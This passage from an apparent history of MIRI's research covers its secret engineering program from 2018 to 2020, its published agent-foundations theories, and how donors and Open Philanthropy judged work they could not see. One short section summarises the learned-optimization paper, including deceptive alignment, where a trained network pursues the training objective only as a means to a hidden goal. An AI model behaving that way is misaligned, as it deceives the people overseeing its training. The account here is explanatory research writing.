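Until then, MIRI had known how to speed up its research only by hiring a rare kind of mathematician who could work very independently. The new projects needed people to write software and run experiments, so MIRI believed that good engineers could also contribute. In its December 2017 fundraiser, it set a goal of hiring about ten new research staff over two years, most of them software engineers. It had previously planned to grow slowly to between 13 and 17 research staff and stay there. In a footnote, MIRI warned donors that "experiment" means "most things tried don't work", and that they should not expect quick success.

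The first engineers were Jesse Liptrap, a mathematician who had worked at Google, and Nick Tarleton, a former lead architect at a search startup. In September 2018 MIRI (2018) announced that it had hired Ben Weinstein-Raun and Buck Shlegeris, a former PayPal software engineer. The best-known recruit, Edward Kmett, joined that November. MIRI (2018) introduced him as a Haskell developer who maintained many of the language's core libraries and had popularized lenses, a tool for reading and changing parts of a larger data structure. Kmett's own project, which Soares considered very ambitious, was to improve programming languages so they could be both fast and able to offer strong formal guarantees. In 2019 he moved to Berkeley, where he also helped with MIRI's engineering projects.

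Hiring went slowly at first. *2018 in Review*, published in May 2019, reported that MIRI had gained three research staff since the 2017 fundraiser, and lowered the gain it expected by the end of 2019 to between six and eight. By that December MIRI had gained eight, and a ninth person was due in February 2020. The ninth would bring the research team to 20, including one person on a six-month trial, up from about 11 two years earlier.

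Spending grew faster than the team, and each year from 2018 to 2020 it exceeded the central forecast in MIRI's fundraiser from the year before. The forecast for 2019 is in MIRI (2018).

| Year | Forecast in the previous fundraiser | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $2.8 million | just over $3.75 million |
| 2019 | $4.8 million | about $6 million |
| 2020 | $6.8 million | slightly over $7.4 million |

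MIRI spent about $2.1 million in 2017. Spending rose in 2018 partly because of recruiting and about $300,000 for a new office, which MIRI had to renovate because the open layout did not suit its researchers. In 2020 MIRI spent more than forecast, largely because it relocated staff and took other precautions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Over the three years it spent around $17 million. This figure covers the whole institute, including agent foundations and recruitment, so the unpublished program cost less, but MIRI's reports do not give a separate figure for it.

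The number of staff also overstates the effort that went into the program. Evan Hubinger, hired in 2019, worked on his own public research agenda. Shlegeris spent about half his time on recruitment and outreach, according to *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, a question-and-answer session he held in November 2019. He taught at the workshops for programmers, selected the participants and did most of the technical interviews for engineering jobs. MIRI ran eight of these workshops in 2018 and eight in 2019, and planned ten for 2020.

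A shortage of time is a more plausible explanation for the program's failure than a shortage of money, since MIRI had funds and was willing to spend them. Five of the eight additional researchers arrived after May 2019, so they had about a year and a half at most to learn the work and contribute to it before MIRI gave up on the program in December 2020. Secrecy made this harder because recruits could not read up on the program before joining. New engineers had to learn it from colleagues, whereas mathematicians starting on agent foundations could begin with the published papers.

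### Reports of progress

MIRI reported on the program every year. The reports included no experiments or theorems, so readers had to rely on how the researchers felt about their work.

In May 2019 MIRI described the previous year's progress as "steady and significant", and in line with its high expectations. But it also said the work was going significantly slower than it would like, partly because of the usual difficulties of software development. It was still very excited about the program and eager to hire more people to speed up the work.

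The same review included a more precise check, but only on agent foundations. Scott Garrabrant, who led that research, had predicted how much progress MIRI would make in five areas during 2018. When he scored the published work afterward, two areas matched his predictions and three fell short. MIRI warned readers not to treat the scores as a measure of its research overall, because more of the work had stayed private than Garrabrant had expected. MIRI then stopped making such predictions because it could not tell what it would disclose in 2019.

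Garrabrant's forecasts were rough and self-graded, but they could show that he had been too optimistic. MIRI could also have recorded predictions about its private work and released the scores without the results. If it kept such scores for the unpublished program, it did not share them. Donors had only general statements that would have been hard to prove wrong.

Soares gave the fullest description of the work in the December 2019 fundraiser. He wrote that progress that year had been slower than he expected, but that he was "steadily feeling less confused each week than the week before". He and his colleagues would get stuck, stare at a difficulty for hours, and realize they had been thinking about it wrongly. As a hypothetical example of what felt like progress, he described noticing that order theory was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated.

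Order theory is the branch of mathematics that studies relations such as "is less than or equal to" or "is contained in". Some pairs of things cannot be ranked under such a relation. For example, the set {1} is contained in {1, 2}, but neither {1} nor {2} is contained in the other. Mathematicians often make progress by finding that several problems have the same structure of this kind, because a theorem about the structure then applies to all of them and there are fewer separate ideas to keep track of.

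But a group can keep simplifying its framework without getting closer to its goal. Soares seems to have been aware of this, because he also said he was disappointed. He had expected exciting results sooner, and he had spent the time "deconfusing" himself and strengthening his frameworks. He hoped these would become a platform for results on the main obstacles to alignment, and he expected such results "reasonably soon". He added that years can pass between sizable results in this kind of research.

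MIRI was asking donors for $1 million when it published this, which gave it a reason to sound hopeful, so its admission of disappointment is more believable than the optimism around it. Despite the disappointment, MIRI still planned to hire about ten more researchers by the end of 2021, because it expected additional staff to speed up the work. A year after publishing this, it was reporting limited progress and looking for other approaches.

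MIRI's researchers could continue for years without results, as critics of publication pressure would want. But they relied on their own sense of becoming less confused, and nobody outside could examine the frameworks that gave them this sense. Shlegeris raised a related problem in his November 2019 session, asking how anyone should work in a field where at least half the "experts" will think their research direction is misguided. Researchers who expect that much disagreement can easily discount even correct criticism.

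### Secrecy among colleagues

The secrecy also limited what researchers could tell each other, at least early in the program. Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and contributed to logical induction, described this in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (October 2021).

As Taylor recalls, MIRI became very secretive about research once its leaders came to believe that AGI might arrive soon. She noticed this belief spreading around the time of an AI conference at Asilomar in early 2017. Many of her colleagues worked on secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them. She and other researchers were told not even to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to discuss their projects with an executive, who could connect people doing similar work.

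If most people answer freely when a colleague asks about their work, a refusal reveals that someone has a secret project. The rule against asking avoids such refusals, but it protects only the fact that a person has a secret. Researchers could have protected the content equally well by saying only that they were working on something private.

The rule also made the executive responsible for noticing every useful connection between researchers' work. There are 55 possible pairs among 11 researchers, and 190 among 20. Two people stuck on the same difficulty, who would normally find out over lunch, would now find out only if the executive understood both projects well enough to see what they had in common. Such overlap is especially hard to spot in deconfusion research, because the researchers often cannot say exactly what their problem is.

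Taylor also says that people discouraged her from writing a blog post about when AGI might arrive, on the grounds that serious public discussion of the question would make AGI come sooner. The post would have contained an estimate but no new algorithm, so by her account the caution extended beyond technical results to general discussion of AI. She later did similar forecasting work in public and invited readers to judge how dangerous that work was.

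Soares replied to Taylor's post that he thought she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, and that he had valued her research. He also felt that she had misunderstood or misconstrued him in a few places, and he recalled that they had regularly miscommunicated before she left. He gave the example of a plan for using advanced AI, which she had presented as something MIRI had to do but he regarded as only his best concrete idea at the time. In his reply he did not discuss the rule about asking colleagues, but he endorsed the recollections of another commenter, orthonormal.

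Readers of Taylor's post disagreed about the rule. Some thought it was ordinary practice, since people who do classified government work learn only what they need to know and are sometimes forbidden to mention certain projects even to members of their own group. One suggested that a group has to set up such rules early, because it may be too late once somebody has a dangerous result. Critics answered that MIRI's best hope was to think better than everyone else about alignment, so its researchers needed to talk to each other without going through a manager. The comparison with classified work is also imperfect, because an intelligence agency usually knows what it is protecting and who might want it, while MIRI was making rules for insights it had not yet had.

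Taylor left before MIRI announced its policy in November 2018, so she cannot say how MIRI worked under it. Her account may describe the problem the policy was meant to solve, since the policy let researchers discuss an idea with colleagues before considering its dangers. If MIRI followed the policy, colleagues could talk more easily after she left, even as MIRI shared less with outsiders. In 2019 MIRI said it had a fairly flat management structure and little bureaucracy, and that it trusted its researchers to form their own views of the alignment problem. This fits poorly with a rule that every question must go through an executive, but it comes from a fundraising post, and MIRI did not say whether the rule still applied.

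The working arrangements changed again in March 2020, when the pandemic closed the Berkeley office. Many researchers moved to quieter, more rural places, where they lived and worked together in quarantine groups. MIRI reported surprisingly large benefits. Coordination felt faster, researchers got feedback sooner, and they put more effort into experiments that could change their plans. MIRI described its decision to move away from the unpublished program as the biggest change of direction to come from these arrangements. But the researchers had also gone another year without the results Soares expected, which might have led them to the same decision even if they had stayed in Berkeley.

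## What MIRI published in the same years

MIRI's researchers continued to publish some of their work while the nondisclosure policy was in force. The main publications were the survey "Embedded Agency" (2018), a paper on learned optimization (2019), and three mathematical theories: Cartesian frames (2020), infra-Bayesianism (2020), and finite factored sets (2021). All but the paper on learned optimization clearly belong to agent foundations, and each of the later four addresses a problem that "Embedded Agency" describes.

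### Agents inside their world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), the paper version of the survey, compares two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, and he can hold every possible game in his head. Emmy, like the agents in MIRI's 2014 agenda, lives inside the world she is trying to change and has to reason about herself.

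Marcus Hutter's AIXI is already a good theory of an agent like Alexei. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so AIXI is not part of any environment it considers. Emmy needs a different theory, and Demski and Garrabrant divide the work into four problems: how she should make decisions, how she can model a world too big to fit in her head, how she can trust a smarter successor, and how she can keep her own parts from working against her.

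Their example for the first problem is a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Suppose the agent is a program that can read its own code. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. If the agent could prove the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing", it would take the $5. The statement would then be true, because "I take the $10" would be false, and in logic an "if" claim with a false condition counts as true. So the agent can prove that if the statement has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, any such statement does have a proof. An agent that searches long enough will find it and take the $5.

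The survey solved none of its four problems but made them precise enough for others to work on. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried to prove that AIXI, Hutter's own theory, fails in the ways people commonly claim. They also reviewed the progress that variants of AIXI had made toward a theory of agents like Emmy.

### Goals that training produces

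*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is about the trouble an agent's own parts can cause. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities for those that score well on some internal objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer, and it may produce a network that is one too, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below".

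Developers then have to match the training objective to what they want (outer alignment) and match the network's own objective to the training objective (inner alignment). Suppose they reward a system for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. The system may learn to go to doors or to go to red things, and its training score would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, a system that had learned to go to red things would skillfully go to the wrong place. A worse case is deceptive alignment, in which the network understands the training objective and pursues it only as a means to some other goal.

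The paper gave the field terms more than a solution, and it stated that researchers understood very little about when training produces mesa-optimizers. People soon used the terms. In 2020, according to MIRI, Hubinger judged 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI partly by inner and outer alignment, and Mark Xu, whom he was mentoring, wrote about whether a common form of gradient descent produces deceptive alignment. Hubinger also wrote a post to clarify the terms.

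This danger was one of Soares's reasons for wanting to replace gradient descent, so MIRI was publicly explaining a problem that it was trying to avoid in its unpublished research. The public work had critics outside MIRI, and Hubinger and his co-authors thanked Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Rohin Shah and many others for comments on earlier versions of the paper.

### Where the agent ends

Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames treats the boundary between an agent and its environment as one of many ways to divide up a situation, whereas most formal models fix it at the start. He posted the theory online in 2020, and *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presented part of it to philosophers. A frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of possible states of the environment, and a rule that gives an outcome for each combination of option and state. In the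 paper's example, a driver chooses a road, and numbers represent how much she likes each outcome.

| | Rainy | Cloudy | Sunny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The seaside road has a good view in the sun, but the driver will be late if she takes it in the rain. The highway is always fast. If she discovers a country road that is just as fast and has a nice view in any weather, the table gains a third row with a 6 in every column. If she then commits to never taking the country road, the table has two rows again. In the theory, the driver with two options is an additive subagent of the driver with three.

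A member of a team is a different kind of subagent. Suppose the driver chooses between the two original roads while a passenger decides whether to leave early or late. Together they have four options, so their table has four rows and three columns. From the driver's point of view, the passenger's choice is part of the environment, so her table has two rows and six columns. Both tables contain the same 12 outcomes and differ only in where the boundary between agent and environment lies. The theory also has exact rules for dropping detail. If the driver in the first table cares only about arriving on time, the cloudy and sunny columns become identical and merge.

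The frames contain no probabilities, so they describe the driver's options but don't determine which road is best on average. The paper left that for later work. Rohin Shah of DeepMind wrote an overview of the theory, which MIRI mentioned in a newsletter, but Garrabrant himself made the clearest later use of the theory. He carried much of it over into finite factored sets because he thought Cartesian frames mostly failed to capture time.

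### Reasoning without the right hypothesis

An agent smaller than its world also has trouble with probability. A standard Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of hypotheses and shifts its confidence among them as evidence arrives. Many guarantees for this method hold only if the true hypothesis is on the list, and Emmy cannot fit a full description of her world into her head. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to handle this case. In its simplest form, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, and the agent takes the action with the highest average payoff under the worst distribution in the set for that action.

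Suppose an agent knows only that the chance of rain is between 20 and 60 percent. A bet that pays $10 if it rains is worth at least $2 on average, and a bet that pays $10 if it stays dry is worth at least $4. The agent prefers a certain $5 to either bet. An agent that assigned rain a single probability could not strictly prefer the $5 to both, because at least one bet would be worth $5 or more on average.

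MIRI considered infra-Bayesianism and Cartesian frames its most interesting public work of 2020. Kosoy later published related results in a 75-page article in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025, on choosing repeatedly among options with partly unknowable payoffs, and in a paper at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2026. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) cites both. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies the theory to agents that learn by trial and error and claims that they do better in the worst case than classical ones.

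The journal article came about five years after the first posts. A researcher who faced a review after two years would have had little to show from this line of work, which fits the complaint about publication pressure. But Kosoy had been posting her ideas openly the whole time.

### Time from statistics

Finite factored sets concern the order of events. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had shown how to infer causes, and therefore order in time, from statistics alone. His methods start from a list of variables already chosen, and they work badly when some variables are exact functions of others. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) starts with only a set of possible situations and their probabilities, and looks for independent factors that could generate them. One variable comes before another if it depends on only some of the factors that determine the other.

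His simplest example works like a noisy telephone line. Suppose a sender transmits a 1 in 20 percent of cases and a 0 otherwise, and the line flips one bit in ten at random. Somebody finds an unlabeled record of both bits and wants to know which came first. The two bits match 90 percent of the time whether the sent bit is 0 or 1, but they match about 97 percent of the time when the received bit is 0 and only 69 percent when it is 1. So the sent bit and the presence of an error can be independent factors, while the received bit depends on both. If that independence is no coincidence, the received bit must come later. Pearl's standard methods, given only the two bits as variables, could not determine the order.

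Garrabrant's main theorem is, roughly, that two variables share no factor, given a third, exactly when they are independent given the third under every choice of probabilities for the factors. In slides for a talk, he rated the subject about as exciting as logical induction, by his "own personal aesthetics". He also used it to define when an embedded agent observes something, which was one of the confusions behind the survey.

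The theory covered only finite sets, and the paper listed many open questions, which others soon began working on. Rohin Shah devoted an issue of his newsletter to explaining the theory. Nine days after Garrabrant posted his discussion of applications in August 2021, a writer called Diffractor posted *Countably Factored Spaces*, which extended the theory to infinitely many factors. LessWrong's index of posts on the subject includes contributions by about a dozen other people up to November 2025.

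Two longer papers followed. One of them, *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024), was written with researchers from universities in Amsterdam, Frankfurt and Copenhagen. One of its examples is the temperature of a gas, which is an exact function of the energies of its particles. Someone who knows either the temperature or the energies learns nothing more about a thermometer reading from the other. A factored space can represent the independence in both cases, but no causal graph of the kind Pearl uses can.

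Garrabrant had not expected his theorem to hold for arbitrary infinite sets, because some events in such sets must have probability zero. Mayer (2024) proved a version for infinite families in *A Theory of Structural Independence*, using a reference distribution to determine which events have probability zero. Mayer also co-authored the paper on factored spaces, so the group developing the theory is small.

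### Garrabrant's forecasts

MIRI had been forecasting its progress since 2015, and Garrabrant took over the forecasts from Soares in 2018. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) used a scale from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress) and regrouped earlier years under new categories based on the survey's four problems. The table gives MIRI's own rating of each year's progress, with the forecast in parentheses.

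| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded world-models | 5 (3) | 5 (5) | 2 (2) | 3 |
| Decision theory | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 3 |
| Robust delegation | 3 (3) | 4 (3) | 4 (1) | 2 |
| Subsystem alignment | – | – | – | 2 |
| Other | – | – | – | 2 |

In the new categories, six of the nine earlier forecasts were exactly right. MIRI warned that this result overstated its accuracy, because merging categories had hidden errors in opposite directions. In the original categories, eight of the 15 forecasts were right. For 2016, for instance, MIRI had expected little progress on trusting smarter successors but made a lot, and had expected modest progress on tolerating errors but made very little.

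MIRI published Garrabrant's scores for 2018 in *2018 in Review* and did not repeat the exercise for 2019. The ratings and forecasts in the 2018 post included results not yet written up but excluded research that MIRI did not expect to make public soon, so they cannot show how the closed work was going.

### Open and closed work compared

By 2026 MIRI's published work had led to theorems, a shared vocabulary and papers by other researchers, while the unpublished program had given outsiders nothing to build on. The two kinds of work differed in many ways besides secrecy, so this contrast does not by itself show that secrecy made MIRI's research worse.

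One problem is that the published work was selected. In 2020 MIRI said its public work was generally "unrepresentative of our research as a whole". Most of the research it ran alongside the unpublished program was also kept private, and some of that may have gone well. Researchers also chose what to publish, and they seldom write up ideas that fail. If a researcher tries ten ideas and publishes the two that work, readers see only two successes. MIRI announced the result of its unpublished program as a whole, so readers saw one large failure and none of the smaller results inside it.

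The published and unpublished work also involved different people. Soares and Yudkowsky led the unpublished program, while Garrabrant and Demski worked on agent foundations and Hubinger had his own agreement to publish. Kosoy, whose research MIRI funded, wrote that the nondisclosure policy had "no direct effect" on her. Before and after the policy, she used her own judgment and made the vast majority of her work public, apart from early ideas that she did not develop. She did not pursue research that she thought would increase the danger from AI. Soares wanted secrecy so that researchers could explore such ideas. Kosoy may therefore have missed some good ideas by working openly, but she still found plenty of research to do.

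The projects also had different standards of success. A new definition succeeds if it is clear and other people can use it to prove things. The unpublished program aimed to find a practical replacement for gradient descent, and Soares gave up on it because he no longer expected it to help align the first AGI systems. None of the five public works provides a way to align such a system, so by his standard they have not succeeded either. The public and unpublished work overlapped most on learned optimization, where the public paper described the danger and the private researchers attempted the much harder task of building something free of it.

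The open researchers also did not face much more publication pressure than the closed ones. MIRI supported both groups, and neither had to publish steadily to stay employed. The open group chose abstract, unfashionable problems and worked on them for years, so publishing did not push it toward easy ones. At most, the comparison measures the effect of secrecy and of losing outside readers.

Even that effect is hard to judge from the later papers. Diffractor's extension took days, and readers commented on the learned optimization paper before it came out. But most of the substantial outside work on these ideas appeared between 2024 and 2026. If MIRI had made the unpublished program public in 2018, help that took as long would have come years after Soares gave up on the program, though quick criticism from a few well-informed readers might have arrived in time.

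## How funders and reviewers judged work they could not see

Outsiders found MIRI's research hard to judge even while it was public. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with AI risk among its main causes, examined the research in 2016 and found few people who clearly had the background to assess it. Its review is still a useful baseline because the reviewers could read nearly all of the work.

### The 2016 review

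MIRI sent five recent papers and results it considered particularly noteworthy, all from agent foundations. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favored newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional hire would contribute. It had four technical advisors: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the four written items, as did one or two outsiders from a group of seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and whether it could make AI safer. Open Philanthropy's staff and advisors then met for a day to compare impressions.

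Overall, the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own. Its one outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have done the work. According to Open Philanthropy, the advisors thought the five items together amounted to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also thought the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

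MIRI said beforehand that reviewers probably would not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made progress. The reception was cool, as MIRI predicted, but by its reasoning no bad review could count against the research. The advisors were not entirely neutral either. Amodei and Olah had just led the competing Google Brain agenda, and Christiano, the most optimistic of the four, may have worked on some of MIRI's earlier papers.

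Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, a figure it chose to signal real but limited support. It thought its assessment might be wrong, credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early, and wanted some people in the field to study how standard approaches could fail. It also thought its money would be more useful at MIRI because it expected traditional sources to give less to MIRI than to most other research it could support. A funder that reasons this way works against publication pressure, because it is more willing to fund research that ordinary reviewers are unlikely to reward.

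To renew the grant after two years, Open Philanthropy would probably need a "stronger and easier-to-evaluate case" for agent foundations, impressive results in machine learning, or some other new benefit. This put publication pressure on the whole institute, because MIRI was expected to make its work easier to judge, even if it did not have to publish in journals. Two years later, MIRI adopted a policy that made its work harder to judge.

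### One expert reader

The fifth item in the review was logical induction. MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so the researchers presented it in person to Dewey and Christiano, who each wrote a review. Open Philanthropy said it would remain very uncertain about the result until it could study a written version.

MIRI released the paper in September 2016, and a machine learning researcher gave it a very positive review. The reviewer remains anonymous, but Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* describes someone interested in AI safety whom the machine learning community generally regards as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was similarly excited about MIRI's technical work. In October 2017, sooner than expected, it gave MIRI $3.75 million over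 three years. Its advisors' opinions still left it skeptical on balance, but it now saw a more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

Open Philanthropy had therefore judged the same result twice. It gave $500,000 after the private presentation and more than seven times as much after publication. The grants aren't directly comparable, because the second covered three years and had other reasons behind it. Still, they suggest that publishing has an advantage over briefing two chosen people, because it can reach an enthusiastic stranger whom MIRI could not have identified in advance.

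Open Philanthropy wanted to supply about half of MIRI's budget. It would consider giving more if the extra spending seemed valuable enough and other donors gave enough to keep its share at or below half, according to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017). MIRI therefore still had to persuade other donors, most of whom would never get a private briefing.

### A donor who stopped giving

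The donor who wrote most about this difficulty used the pseudonym Larks. In *2020 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, Larks explained that the reviews, written every year since 2016, covered what each AI safety organization had produced, to help donors decide where to give. Larks was a sympathetic judge who had once been a summer fellow at MIRI, had friends there and had donated for many years.

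Larks was already uneasy in 2017. When asked for its main achievements that year, MIRI pointed to work on its own research forum. Larks considered this work unfinished and gave credit only for completed papers, so 2017 looked weaker than 2016. Larks warned that without papers, MIRI might do valuable work that was "increasingly illegible from the outside". Larks was openly applying publication pressure, but to evaluate the research, not out of attachment to journals.

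In the 2018 review, Larks called the new policy "very awkward to deal with". Donors who refuse to fund secret work encourage researchers to reveal dangerous ideas for money, but those who fund it on trust can end up paying people who have nothing to show. Larks listed other reasons a group might publish nothing, including a failure to produce anything publishable and its members' enjoyment of believing they had exciting secrets.

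Larks considered a few solutions. Donors could rely on researchers whose moral code they understood and trusted completely, but Larks did not put MIRI, or most other organizations, in that category. Employees might expose wrongdoing without leaking dangerous ideas. Or the major donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to everyone else. Larks wrote that if MIRI was doing this, it had not disclosed it.

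Larks decided not to donate to MIRI that year, writing that the lack of disclosure made it impossible to do so "in good faith". Larks also cited MIRI's large budget and reserves, so secrecy may not fully explain the decision. Larks donated instead to other groups, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley.

The 2019 review came to the same conclusion, even though Larks called that year's public paper on learned optimization excellent. Larks added that the apparent intelligence of MIRI's researchers was only partly reassuring, because talented, reclusive teams had spent years on pointless work before. Larks also thought two academic critics had shown that MIRI's researchers misunderstood some of the philosophy they were attacking. Secrecy, Larks thought, had probably made the researchers more isolated. MIRI replied that a leading philosophy journal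 had just accepted one of its papers on decision theory.

Soares had admitted in December 2019 that progress was slower than he expected, but Larks gave this little weight. In Larks's view, organizations' reports on themselves differ mostly because some are more optimistic or better at selling themselves than others. Discounting these reports protected donors from boasting, but it also led Larks to discount a warning that proved accurate when the program failed a year later.

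A reviewer who credits only visible work can also overlook some of it. A reader pointed out in 2021 that neither that year's review nor the previous one mentioned infra-Bayesianism, which MIRI had highlighted in 2020. Larks agreed that it seemed connected to MIRI and perhaps belonged in the reviews.

### What donors gave

MIRI opened its 2018 fundraiser four days after announcing the policy. The first target, $500,000, would cover the gap between what it had already raised that year and its expected spending in 2019. The second, $1.2 million, would let its income keep up with faster growth. MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) gives the final total as $951,817 from 348 donors, which passed the first target but missed the second by about $250,000.

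A year earlier MIRI had raised $2,504,625 from 358 donors, so the total fell by 62 percent. MIRI had feared that secrecy would reduce donations, but part of the fall may have had another cause. The 2017 total included $763,970 in the cryptocurrency Ethereum from its co-founder Vitalik Buterin, and cryptocurrency prices were much lower by the end of 2018. Holders of cryptocurrency gave about 6 percent of that year's total. The number of donors fell by only 3 percent, while the average donation, excluding Buterin's gift, fell from about $4,900 to $2,700. If secrecy had put many people off, the number of donors should have fallen more, unless new donors replaced them. Matching campaigns, which MIRI credited with much of the fundraiser's success, may have attracted some new donors.

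The evidence from other grants is mixed. In April 2020 MIRI (2020) announced $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports work on threats to humanity. MIRI had counted on $600,000 and gave no reason for the difference. It also received $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations for similar projects, and said the fund would publish its reasons within a couple of weeks. A few months earlier, Larks had planned to donate to the same fund, so a little of that money may have reached MIRI after all. Donors to a pooled fund leave its managers to judge secret research.

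Open Philanthropy's support grew much more than these changes.

| Award | Amount | Period | Basis for the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | A signal of limited support |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | An expert's praise for logical induction, and an aim to cover about half the budget |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Combined judgments of a committee |
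| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Combined judgments of a committee |

The 2019 grant supplemented the one from 2017, and its total includes money added that November. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* attributes the amount to the Committee for Effective Altruism Support, which advised on grants to groups connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and it gave the same explanation for the 2020 grant, the largest MIRI had received until then.

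Ben Delo of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX was going to provide $1.46 million of the 2020 grant. Open Philanthropy later dropped its partnership with him, and other funders replaced the money. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* records the remaining $6,243,750.

Before the policy, Open Philanthropy had spent months on a review and published its reasons at length. Under the policy, it awarded $10.4 million, more than twice as much as before, and explained each of the two grants in a few sentences. In neither explanation did it mention anyone examining the private research or claim that the research had become more convincing, although doubts about its value had been the main argument against MIRI in 2016.

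Open Philanthropy's funding grew mostly because MIRI's budget did. Open Philanthropy had aimed to pay about half of MIRI's costs. The 2020 grant and the money still due from the 2019 grant together came to $4.38 million a year, which MIRI put at roughly 60 percent of its expected budgets for 2020 and 2021. Half would have been around $3.65 million. The funder's share therefore rose only moderately, while MIRI's spending had more than tripled since 2017. Open Philanthropy could have increased its funding this much without changing its opinion of the research.

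### Whether to fund unseen research

Donors who credit only visible work argue that secrecy hides failure, and a small calculation shows how. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a research group is making progress. In any year, a group that is making progress publishes something convincing with probability 0.8, and a group that is stuck manages it with probability 0.2. If an open group publishes nothing for a year, the chance that it is making progress falls to

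(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.10.

If an open group publishes something convincing, the donor's estimate rises to about 63 percent. A secret group publishes nothing whether or not it succeeds, so the estimate stays at 30 percent no matter how many years pass. The policy therefore protects a stuck group from losing donors' confidence, but also prevents a successful group from gaining it. A group that knows it is stuck has more to gain from secrecy, so donors have reason to be suspicious when a group asks for it.

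Kosoy accepted that donors could fairly judge organizations by their public output alone, but in a reply to Larks she denied that this ruled out organizations with secrets. She compared secret research to management overhead, which also uses up donations without directly producing anything visible. Donors still support charities that have managers, and they can compare a charity's results with its total costs. A donor who took this approach would have compared MIRI's public work in 2019 with the whole $6 million it spent that year, so MIRI would have looked expensive but could still have qualified.

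Larks also compared output with budgets, so the two views were closer than they seemed. They differed on whether secrecy should count against a group for reasons beyond the money it uses up. The comparison with overhead misses part of Larks's worry, because secrecy can hide the failure of a group's main program, which spending on managers rarely does.

The opposing view is that donors can rely on what they know about the researchers. One commenter on the 2019 review was not worried that MIRI would abuse its secrecy, and expected its day-to-day work to stay much the same. The commenter doubted that MIRI had lost much scrutiny, because most of academia and industry had never been interested in its work. Even sympathetic readers such as Christiano had mostly said they did not see why the approach would succeed, and the commenter thought they would probably never have proved it wrong.

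Another participant answered that Open Philanthropy had evaluated MIRI's work and made a substantial donation because of the logical induction paper. The commenter agreed, and wanted MIRI to keep publishing a few clear results for that reason. The commenter was also glad that Soares had admitted his disappointment, because without such reports MIRI might one day announce that "for the past few years we've increasingly realised this research is doomed". MIRI's announcement about a year later came close to this, though Soares's warning had made it less surprising.

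A donor's trust in the researchers' honesty can protect against fraud, but honest and capable people can work on a bad idea for years. Larks's proposal that major donors read the secret work would address that risk better. MIRI had already shown logical induction to two reviewers in confidence. It could have shown the unpublished program to a few outsiders on the same terms and let them announce only whether they thought it was making progress. A few reviewers would still have been no substitute for the broad readership through which logical induction found its strongest supporter, and they would have needed courage to give a bad verdict that nobody else could check. Even so, other donors would have had more evidence than MIRI's own reports of its progress.

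### The cost MIRI feared

MIRI had expected secrecy to make it harder for donors to tell whether its work deserved support, and it did. Larks said so directly, and even the commenter who trusted MIRI depended on its yearly statements. But secrecy had little visible effect on MIRI's income. By December 2020, MIRI had received about $6.4 million that year, against spending of slightly more than $7.4 million in an unusually expensive year. Open Philanthropy gave $4.38 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (another funder of work on threats to humanity) gave $903,000, and everyone else gave about $1.1 million. The $903,000 included a new award of $563,000 for future research.

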